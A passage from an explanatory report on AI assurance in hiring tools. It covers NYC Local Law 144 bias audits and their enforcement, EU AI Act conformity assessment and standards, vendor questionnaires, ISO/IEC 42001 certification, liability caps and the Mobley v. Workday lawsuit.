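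Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in a few, far more applicants had missing data than complete data. In the city's own worked example, a résumé screener selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants, a ratio of 0.85, but the sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Native American, the ratio would be 0.12 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.78 if it had selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for the real audits in the same way and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

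Some audits barely tested the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors also applied the regulation's one-line definition of an impact ratio differently. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison.

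The city also left auditors to work out, among other things, how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). The people Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Not every firm that had published audits agreed to take part, so the interviews may miss some views, but assurance providers told the British regulators about similar problems with access.

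### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, but the wide gap suggests either that the requirements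 are too loose for two reviewers to agree on, or that one reviewer didn't look very hard. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the lack of complaints is poor support for that because most complaints would not have reached the department.

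The department also cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, and DLA Piper advises employers. Both firms benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement, but they agree on the main findings.

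In the same month, the New York City Council passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It doesn't change what private employers have to do.

### Criterion audits

Some auditors have tried to supply what the law left out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", which borrows from financial auditing and has the auditor work from a public list of criteria. The researchers all worked for BABL AI, a firm that had used the method for Local Law 144 audits since 2022.

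Lam and colleagues list 14 audit criteria for the New York law. Eight concern the statistics. For example, the company must define the tool and the dataset, and justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since interview rates and hiring rates can give different ratios. Three require someone in the company to be accountable for the risk of bias, with defined duties and evidence of having carried them out. The last three require a risk assessment. The law doesn't require the last two groups, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor needs them to judge the quality of the statistics. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters rarely look past the first page of results, the auditor will ask whether the company measured who reached that page.

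The company runs the bias test itself and submits the documents. The auditor reviews them against each criterion, then checks that they are genuine, perhaps by watching staff repeat a calculation or by reading the system's logs. The auditor then publishes a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict, and issues a certificate. Lam and colleagues think this arrangement makes auditors more independent, because auditors who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They concede that having auditors run the tests may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

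An employer would learn much more from a published pass or fail on each point than from a table of ratios alone. But the method has the same limitation as SOC 2. The criteria require the company to disclose its impact ratios, not to reach any particular level, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could apparently pass if the company had measured it carefully. Some criteria also use words such as "appropriate", which two auditors could interpret differently.

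A company that dislikes a demanding audit can also hire a less strict auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to pass the audit. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions reward auditors for doing the minimum. Licensing auditors is one possible remedy.

Another firm, Eticas, built software to run the law's tests automatically. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports problems with unreliable data and with which groups the tests include. Automation makes audits cheaper, but it can't fill in race data that applicants didn't provide.

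### Whether the law failed

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where Groves works, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. It could find only around 20 employers with a published audit. Because of null compliance, that small number is weaker evidence than it looks. The contents of the reports and the Comptroller's findings are stronger evidence, because they concern employers that did publish and a regulator that had the reports.

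Wright and colleagues also criticize the law, but they think it is making some early progress. It makes employers measure what their tools do, and a few seem to have stopped using them in New York. It also created a market for audits that had barely existed. It gave auditors a common measure, without which Gerchick and colleagues could hardly have combined 116 audits into one dataset and found the errors.

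These gains are real, but they help researchers and auditors more than job applicants. Nobody knows whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down as a result. An applicant who did find a report would also need to know how the tool compares with human recruiters, who may well be worse, but no employer has to publish an impact ratio for them.

Several of the defects would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format, version numbers and a clear account of where the data came from. Pooling is harder to fix because each employer would have to publish its own selection rates at its own cut-off. As long as those figures can be used against it in a federal case, an employer has a strong reason to prefer the pooled average.

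## The EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act regulates them with the same method the EU uses for lifts and medical devices. A company follows one procedure, declares that its product meets EU law and puts the letters CE on it. The company can then sell the product throughout the EU without separate approval from each of the 27 member states.

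The EU AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market, whereas New York put its duties on employers. The screening firm would assess its tool once, and that assessment would be valid wherever in the Union an employer bought the tool. This would be a big improvement on gathering evidence for one customer at a time, but the rules don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

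### From essential requirements to the CE marking

EU product laws contain essential requirements, which describe a result to achieve or a risk to control and leave the technical solution open. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers write them this way so that the law doesn't become outdated as technology changes. The essential requirements for high-risk AI, in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

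Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission asks one or more of Europe's three official standards bodies to write a standard. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From the day of publication, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities in every member state must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then persuade the authorities that its own solution is good enough.

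Lawmakers write the requirement and leave most of the criterion for meeting it to the standards bodies. The European Commission can reject a standard that is too vague to provide that criterion. In a decision on radio equipment, it withheld the presumption of conformity from part of a standard whose subjective performance criteria it described as "lacking objectively verifiable criteria and specified limits".

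The provider then carries out the conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The marking is the provider's own statement, like the supplier's declaration that IBM's researchers imitated in their FactSheets. Only some kinds of product are also examined by someone else.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act has two procedures for stand-alone systems. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system. Under the other procedure, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work) examines the provider's quality-management system and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out which providers must use each procedure.

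| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed stand-alone uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
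| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

If a biometric system that needs a notified body is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. The Commission can issue its own "common specifications" where standards are missing.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) expects the vast majority of stand-alone high-risk systems to use internal control, which involves no outside assessor. Lawmakers thought certifiers had too little experience with such systems to assess them all from the start. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring tools and other uses, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

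*AI Agents Under EU Law* also goes too far in saying that every AI system in a regulated product will need outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, confirms in its preamble that a manufacturer can keep using a procedure based on harmonised standards where the product's own law allows one. To avoid outside assessment this way, the manufacturer must also have applied standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and most of those standards don't exist yet. The amendment also moved machinery out of this group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate rules on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

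### What the screening firm would have to do

The Act classifies the firm's tool as high-risk because it filters job applications. In New York, an employer can decide privately that the law doesn't cover its tool. An EU provider can also argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The screening firm can't make that argument because its tool profiles people.

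The firm would first define the tool's intended purpose, for example to rank applicants for office jobs by their résumés. It would then set up the processes the Act requires, including ones for managing risks and checking its data for bias. It would also write the technical documentation, which describes how the firm designed and tested the tool and includes signed and dated test reports. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the documentation must also list the accuracy metrics, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. The AI company's documents would help the firm describe the language model, but they needn't include test results, so the firm would have to run its own tests.

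The firm then makes the three checks in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (Springlex, 2024). It verifies that its quality-management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the essential requirements. Finally, it verifies that it develops the tool, and monitors it after sale, as the documentation describes.

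If the tool passes the assessment, the firm signs the declaration, shows the CE marking in the software, and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration, the technical documentation and the records of its quality-management system for ten years after the tool goes on the market, and any logs under its control for at least six months.

The 2026 amendment helps the firm a little. It lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, which previously only companies with fewer than ten staff could do. It also lets employers that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, as providers of those systems already could. This removes a legal obstacle to the kind of test that New York requires.

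A careful self-assessment doesn't necessarily count as a conformity assessment under the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess a system that recognises emotions from faces. It concludes that the result was useful but did not qualify, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and doesn't follow the procedure that ends in an EU declaration of conformity.

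The declaration carries more weight than a system card because a national authority can demand the file that supports it and fine a provider that has broken the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. These fines will deter carelessness only if authorities ask for the files, and New York's regulator rarely did.

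Others who rely on the assessment would get less from it. An employer receives instructions for use, which include the tool's accuracy and known limitations, but has no general right to see the technical documentation. An insurer or reseller would have to negotiate for access to it. Rejected applicants are in the weakest position. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued over a high-risk system obtain evidence about it, but the Commission has withdrawn the proposal.

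### The state of the standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards bodies, to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedure. A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and others comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry went well, and called this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version, and work on that version would begin immediately after publication. A provider that uses a first edition should therefore expect to revise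 its file before long.

The quality management standard, circulated in draft as prEN 18286, was the first to be completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) seems to go too far in declaring that the standard "changes everything". The standard supports compliance mainly with Article 17, so it would help the screening firm organise its development, documentation and record-keeping. But a well-organised firm can still sell a tool that misses 40% of qualified women, like the one in the earlier example. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation.

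Most of the standards for the AI system itself are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list from July, includes drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May. By late October, the European Parliament's researchers had found only one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286.

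The way the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because whoever writes the standards decides much of what the law will mean in practice.

### Turning "appropriate" accuracy into a test

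Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. The Commission has told the standards bodies that the Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system does the task it was designed for. The narrower measure can be very misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that told everyone they didn't have it could score about as well.

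The screening tool has a milder version of this problem. Of the 2,000 applicants in the earlier example, recruiters judged 600 qualified. The tool passed 540, of whom 420 were qualified.

| Measure | Calculation | All applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 85% | 88% | 82% |
| Precision | Qualified people passed ÷ everyone passed | 78% | 80% | 75% |
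| Recall | Qualified people passed ÷ all qualified people | 70% | 80% | 60% |

A tool that rejected everyone would be 70% accurate, because 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants weren't qualified. The firm would probably rather advertise 85% accuracy than 70% recall, though recall matters more to a qualified applicant. The firm could improve recall by lowering the cut-off, but recruiters would have to read more unsuitable résumés.

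Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the threshold. Each involves a judgement about which errors are worse. They explain that comparing a system with a human doesn't settle the matter, because the human could be an average practitioner or the best one, and the right comparison depends on the system's role. An AI system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor may not need to. For the same reason, 70% recall might be acceptable if recruiters also read the rejected résumés, but much less so if nobody does.

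Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the forthcoming standards to cover how providers should select, measure and document their metrics, but to leave numerical thresholds to the providers and eventually to the authorities. Standards bodies tend to avoid hard ethical questions, and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across such varied uses. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it was unclear in April 2026 whether anyone was developing them.

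This is an old difficulty in software regulation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues, who found 255 studies that reported challenges in making software comply with regulations. In 96 of them, one challenge was how abstract the regulations were. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the Act less abstract by breaking its requirements into smaller ones and matching each with verification activities taken from standards and recognised practice. A shared list like this could save the firm a lot of interpretation and make its evidence easier to compare with a competitor's, but two assessors could still carry out the same activity and disagree about whether 70% is enough.

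A single European threshold might be a bad idea, for the same reason that some British assurance providers wanted a separate standard for each use. But if each AI provider sets its own threshold, two hiring tools can carry the same CE marking even though one misses twice as many qualified applicants as the other.

### The shortage of notified bodies

No member state had formally designated a notified body under the Act by early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The screening firm doesn't need one, but the provider of a biometric system such as face recognition does, because standards are still lacking and it can't choose internal control without them. If there were still neither standards nor notified bodies in December 2027, that provider could not lawfully put a new system on the market unless the Commission had issued common specifications.

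The 2026 amendment is meant to increase the supply of notified bodies. Where existing product laws have a suitable procedure, an organisation can become a notified body under both the product law and the AI Act through one application and one assessment. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws may also assess the AI in such products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, so it will help manufacturers that prepare early more than those that wait. Neither measure increases the number of trained assessors, whom the British providers had already found scarce.

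### When an update requires a new assessment

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes three ways the Act deals with change: an assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards, and a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the essential requirements or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

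It is sometimes easy to tell whether a change requires a new assessment. The screening firm can redesign its login page without one, but it needs one if it starts selling the tool to employers that want to rank existing staff for redundancy, because the tool's purpose has changed.

Replacing Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 is harder to classify. The intended purpose stays the same, but the change may affect compliance, so the firm has to do most of the reassessment to find out whether it needs one. The same applies when the AI company alters the model without being asked, because the definition covers any change to the system, whoever makes it.

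The firm could prepare for this by stating in its original documentation that it will move to a newer version of the same model if that version keeps recall for both men and women above a specified level on the same 2,000 applications. A new version that passed would arguably be a planned change, and the original assessment would still apply. This would be one of the few ways to keep AI evidence valid after an update, but the firm would have to commit to a number in advance. How much change an authority would let a provider plan for is uncertain, and a plan that covered any future model from any developer would probably be too broad.

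An employer that buys the tool and substantially modifies it, perhaps by rewriting the scoring instructions, can also become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duty to assess it.

### The case for and against the delay

The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months, as the National Law Review reported. The regulation also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by one year.

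In the preamble, the Parliament and the Council explain that the standards, national authorities and conformity-assessment arrangements were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument is strong for biometric systems, because their providers might have had no procedure they could lawfully complete. It also has some force for the screening firm, because forty people would have had to interpret seven articles of law without a standard and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared.

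However, the firm could have assessed itself without the standards, because EU product law expects providers and authorities to be able to judge compliance even when no standard exists. The delay gives the firm better instructions for the paperwork. But if Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right about what the standards will contain, the firm will still have to do the hardest part, choosing its own accuracy threshold, in December 2027 with little more guidance than it had before.

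Most of the harm from the delay falls on job applicants. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. (The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is itself a campaigner.) The delay may last longer than 16 months for some products, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Under the later start date, a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 would probably be exempt too, although a tool that depends on a rented language model may not stay unchanged for long.

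## What business customers ask of AI suppliers

If an employer wants to use the screening firm's tool in 2027, its purchasing department will send the firm a questionnaire, ask for certificates and then negotiate a contract, without waiting for the EU's rules to start. The firm's answers can affect the contract. Replies to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Vendor Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2024), for example, help the customer's lawyers decide which terms they must include.

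### Shared questionnaires

Some buyers write their own questionnaires. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) has columns for yes, no and comments, plus one for ACLU staff. A small supplier can't answer dozens of such forms well, so several industry bodies maintain common questionnaires.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns a list of controls into questions. For instance, the control "Establish audit policies" becomes "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" The supplier answers each question and gives its justification and evidence. The questionnaire has 320 questions based on 247 control objectives, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Suppliers choose the controls that fit their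 role, so the AI company would answer as a model provider and the screening firm as an application provider.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) explains that a supplier can file its answers in the Alliance's registry and obtain a label called "STAR for AI Level 1". The label is based on a self-assessment, so a customer knows that the supplier has answered the questions but still has to find out whether the answers are true.

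Shared Assessments, an organisation that specialises in supplier risk, publishes another common form, the SIG. The full version has 627 questions and the short one 128, according to Wolfia's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?* (2026). Suppliers take much of the material for their answers from their SOC 2 reports and security policies. The 2026 edition refers to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. These cross-references only show the buyer which question belongs with which part of the standard, so Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* goes too far when it promises that the cross-referencing "ensures" buyers can assess a supplier's AI practices for fairness.

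American universities share a form called HECVAT. The University of Massachusetts asks AI suppliers to keep a completed copy ready, which it says speeds up the contract. A supplier can give every university the same completed form, but each university evaluates it according to its own needs, as EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* explains. One university's approval therefore doesn't bind another.

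### What the questions cover

The questions vary widely across four more forms. ProcessUnity, which runs a supplier-risk questionnaire, announced eight AI questions for March 2026. GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026) is a 37-item form for companies that sell to American governments. The *FactSheet for AI Systems* comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. SHRM's *AI for HR Tool Evaluation Checklist* (2026) is for buyers of human resources software.

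| Form | Model updates | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessUnity's AI questions | Does the supplier log and document every model version? | Does it have policies and procedures for fairness and non-discrimination? | No request for results |
| GovRAMP | Can the customer delay an update or return to an earlier version? | No question | No question |
| GovAI Coalition | How often do the models change, and can the customer keep the current one? | Which biases does the tool have, and has anyone studied them? | Which metrics does the supplier use, and what are its results? |
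| SHRM | No question about changes of model | Has the supplier tested the tool for people from diverse backgrounds? | Uptime, speed and the quality of reports |

The screening firm's log of model versions would help it answer the first three forms. Its fairness test would be useful for the Coalition and SHRM. GovRAMP's form has no obvious place for the test except under known limitations or further comments, with a suggested limit of 500 characters. That omission is easier to defend because GovRAMP describes the form as a first step and not a full purchasing tool.

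The firm could truthfully answer yes to all eight of ProcessUnity's questions while its tool missed 40% of qualified women. GovRAMP's question about delaying updates would be harder for the firm to answer, because the AI company decides how long an old model stays available.

The most useful question for an employer may be one that SHRM includes: "Can we export all AI decisions and scores for independent analysis?" If the supplier agrees, the employer can calculate pass rates for its own applicants instead of trusting a test on someone else's. The employer would still need to know the applicants' sex and which of them were qualified.

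*HR Gets Help Vetting AI Tools* (Lewis, 2022) reports that in December 2021, more than a dozen large companies, including Walmart and Nike, committed to using a set of 55 questions about bias in suppliers' hiring and workforce tools. Such questions help only if suppliers answer them.

### What suppliers write in reply

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed for the GovAI Coalition and interviewed 19 people who supplied AI or worked for public agencies. Two researchers scored how much each FactSheet disclosed, using a three-point scale from an outside organisation.

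Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, although the form explicitly requests them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no number. Other suppliers gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test behind it. None reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't repeat the tests or compare two products.

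The interviews suggest this is because suppliers saw the forms as a chance to advertise and worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. The Coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry. In answer to a question about performance, one supplier reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which could matter a great deal to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct. The Coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, so each agency has to judge the answers itself.

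Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation. An agency can follow up a vague answer, and a supplier may disclose more in private than in a public registry. Buyers may therefore get the information despite the low scores. But what a supplier tells one buyer in private stays with that buyer, and the low scores show that a second buyer can't get it by reading the form.

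Governments can also put their requirements into the contract. The GovAI Coalition released standard clauses for AI systems alongside its FactSheet in March 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to prohibit suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The requirement is clear, but an agency would find a breach hard to detect.

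In the EU, public buyers can use model clauses, updated in March 2025, that turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contractual duties. A city that bought the screening tool on these terms could enforce those duties before the Act's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. The city and the firm would still have to agree on how accurate the tool must be.

### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

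Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often fall back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates when suppliers' answers give little information. The certificate an AI supplier is most likely to offer is ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work, as ISO 9001 does for quality. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, monitor how well its procedures work, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records which ones it uses, and why it has left out any others, in a statement of applicability.

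An outside certifier audits the organisation in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. The organisation must correct any serious failure before it gets a certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and does a fuller audit before renewal.

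Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how to plan an audit and decide how long it will take. Accreditation bodies can use it to check whether a certifier is competent. This helps establish who is qualified to audit AI, but only for audits of management systems. Companies without accreditation can still sell certificates, so buyers need to check who issued them.

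Suppose the screening firm applies. Its own procedure requires it to run the 2,000 test applications before each release. If recall for women is more than ten percentage points below recall for men, the product director must approve the release and review the gap within six months. At stage 2, the auditor picks three releases and finds the test results for each, which show recall of 80% for men and 60% for women. The director signed all three approvals and held the reviews on time.

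The firm has followed its procedure, so the auditor may well find that it conforms to the standard. The auditor could object if the firm had skipped a test or ignored the risk to women. But the standard doesn't set a minimum recall, and it isn't the auditor's job to choose one. An employer that reads the certificate won't see the test results.

The employer also needs to read the scope statement, which sets out the activities and sites the certificate covers. A firm with two products might have certified only the team behind its résumé screener, and an employer buying its video-interview tool could easily miss that. A certificate held by the company that supplies the language model doesn't cover the screening firm either. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, announced in January 2025, concerns how Anthropic manages its own AI.

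Like a SOC 2 report, the certificate can serve every customer, and it should remain valid when the firm switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, as long as the firm manages the change properly. Other assessors can use it too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to examine SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 or similar reports where applicable. An employer that receives both a certificate and an audit report may therefore have less independent evidence than it thinks, because the second auditor may have relied on the first auditor's work.

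### Liability caps and indemnities

If the tool causes a loss, the contract determines how much the employer can recover from the firm. Model vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months, and software suppliers often do the same.

Suppose an employer pays the screening firm $20,000 a year, the firm pays the AI company $50,000, and both contracts have this cap. Rejected applicants sue the employer, which settles for $2 million. Even if the employer can prove that the firm broke their contract, it recovers at most $20,000. If the fault lay in the language model, the firm can recover at most $50,000 from the AI company, and that may have to cover claims from all the firm's customers.

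Many contracts also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from a particular kind of claim. Model vendors offer indemnities mainly for intellectual property claims. Such an indemnity might protect the screening firm if an author claimed that the model had copied her book, but it wouldn't cover a discrimination claim.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that vendors' liability caps pass the remaining risk to the businesses that deploy AI, and from them to consumers. A large employer may be able to negotiate a higher cap with the screening firm. The firm is much less likely to get one from the AI company, so it could promise its customers more than it can recover. With only forty staff, it might not be able to pay the difference.

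Questionnaire answers can be more valuable when they are written into the contract. If the contract includes the firm's statement that it tests every release for bias, and the firm has stopped doing so, the employer can claim for breach of contract. That gives the firm a reason to answer carefully but also to avoid specifics, which may help explain why some of the FactSheets are vague.

### Mobley v. Workday

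A liability cap binds only the companies that sign the contract, so it doesn't limit what a rejected applicant can claim. An American lawsuit has shown that applicants may be able to sue the supplier directly.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software and that all of them turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

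In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she gave the age claim preliminary approval as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. That July she extended it to people screened with HiredScore, a hiring tool that Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

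The case gives both the buyer and the seller a reason to want proof. An employer remains responsible for its hiring decisions, so it wants evidence that the tool doesn't unfairly reject older applicants. The screening firm can no longer assume that only its customers will have to answer for discrimination. It will want records of how each employer set the cut-off and whether recruiters looked at applicants below it, since those choices could produce a disparity that the firm would have to defend.

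Existing evidence may not cover what a customer needs to know. New York's bias audits cover sex and race or ethnicity but not age, so a hiring tool could have a clean audit that doesn't show whether it discriminates by age, the main question in the Workday collective action. HiredScore tells customers that it is included in the Data & Trust Alliance's safeguards, a set of 55 questions that Walmart and others adopted. That suggests it takes bias seriously, but an employer would also need the tool's rejection rates by age. Measuring them is risky for the firm because the applicants' lawyers may be able to obtain the results.

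### Why so few buyers pay for outside assurance

Despite these stakes, few employers pay an independent assessor, according to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The paper concludes that demand for assurance falls short of its value. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners.

Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, describes five barriers to AI assurance from the Partnership's report. Many organisations don't understand the risks of AI, and many don't know that independent assurance exists. Some are waiting for regulation to settle. Developers worry about giving outsiders access to their models, and the largest ones have their own testing teams. Wahl works for Armilla, an AI insurance company that would gain from more assurance. But Pratt, writing for the Partnership itself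 in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, gives much the same list, without the in-house teams.

In a poll at a workshop the Partnership co-hosted in Glasgow, 52% of respondents named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Of the 76 people who answered a question about what would increase demand, 46% chose legislation. Respondents were attending a summit on AI standards, so the poll is better evidence of what specialists think than of what buyers want.

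Sources closer to buyers support part of the Partnership's explanation. An account on WiredGov of a May 2026 workshop on AI procurement, held by the trade body techUK, says that buyers rarely ask for model cards, largely because most procurement staff can't interpret them. One city official told Kuehnert and colleagues that how the AI worked didn't matter as long as it solved the problem. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, also found that a lack of understanding was limiting demand.

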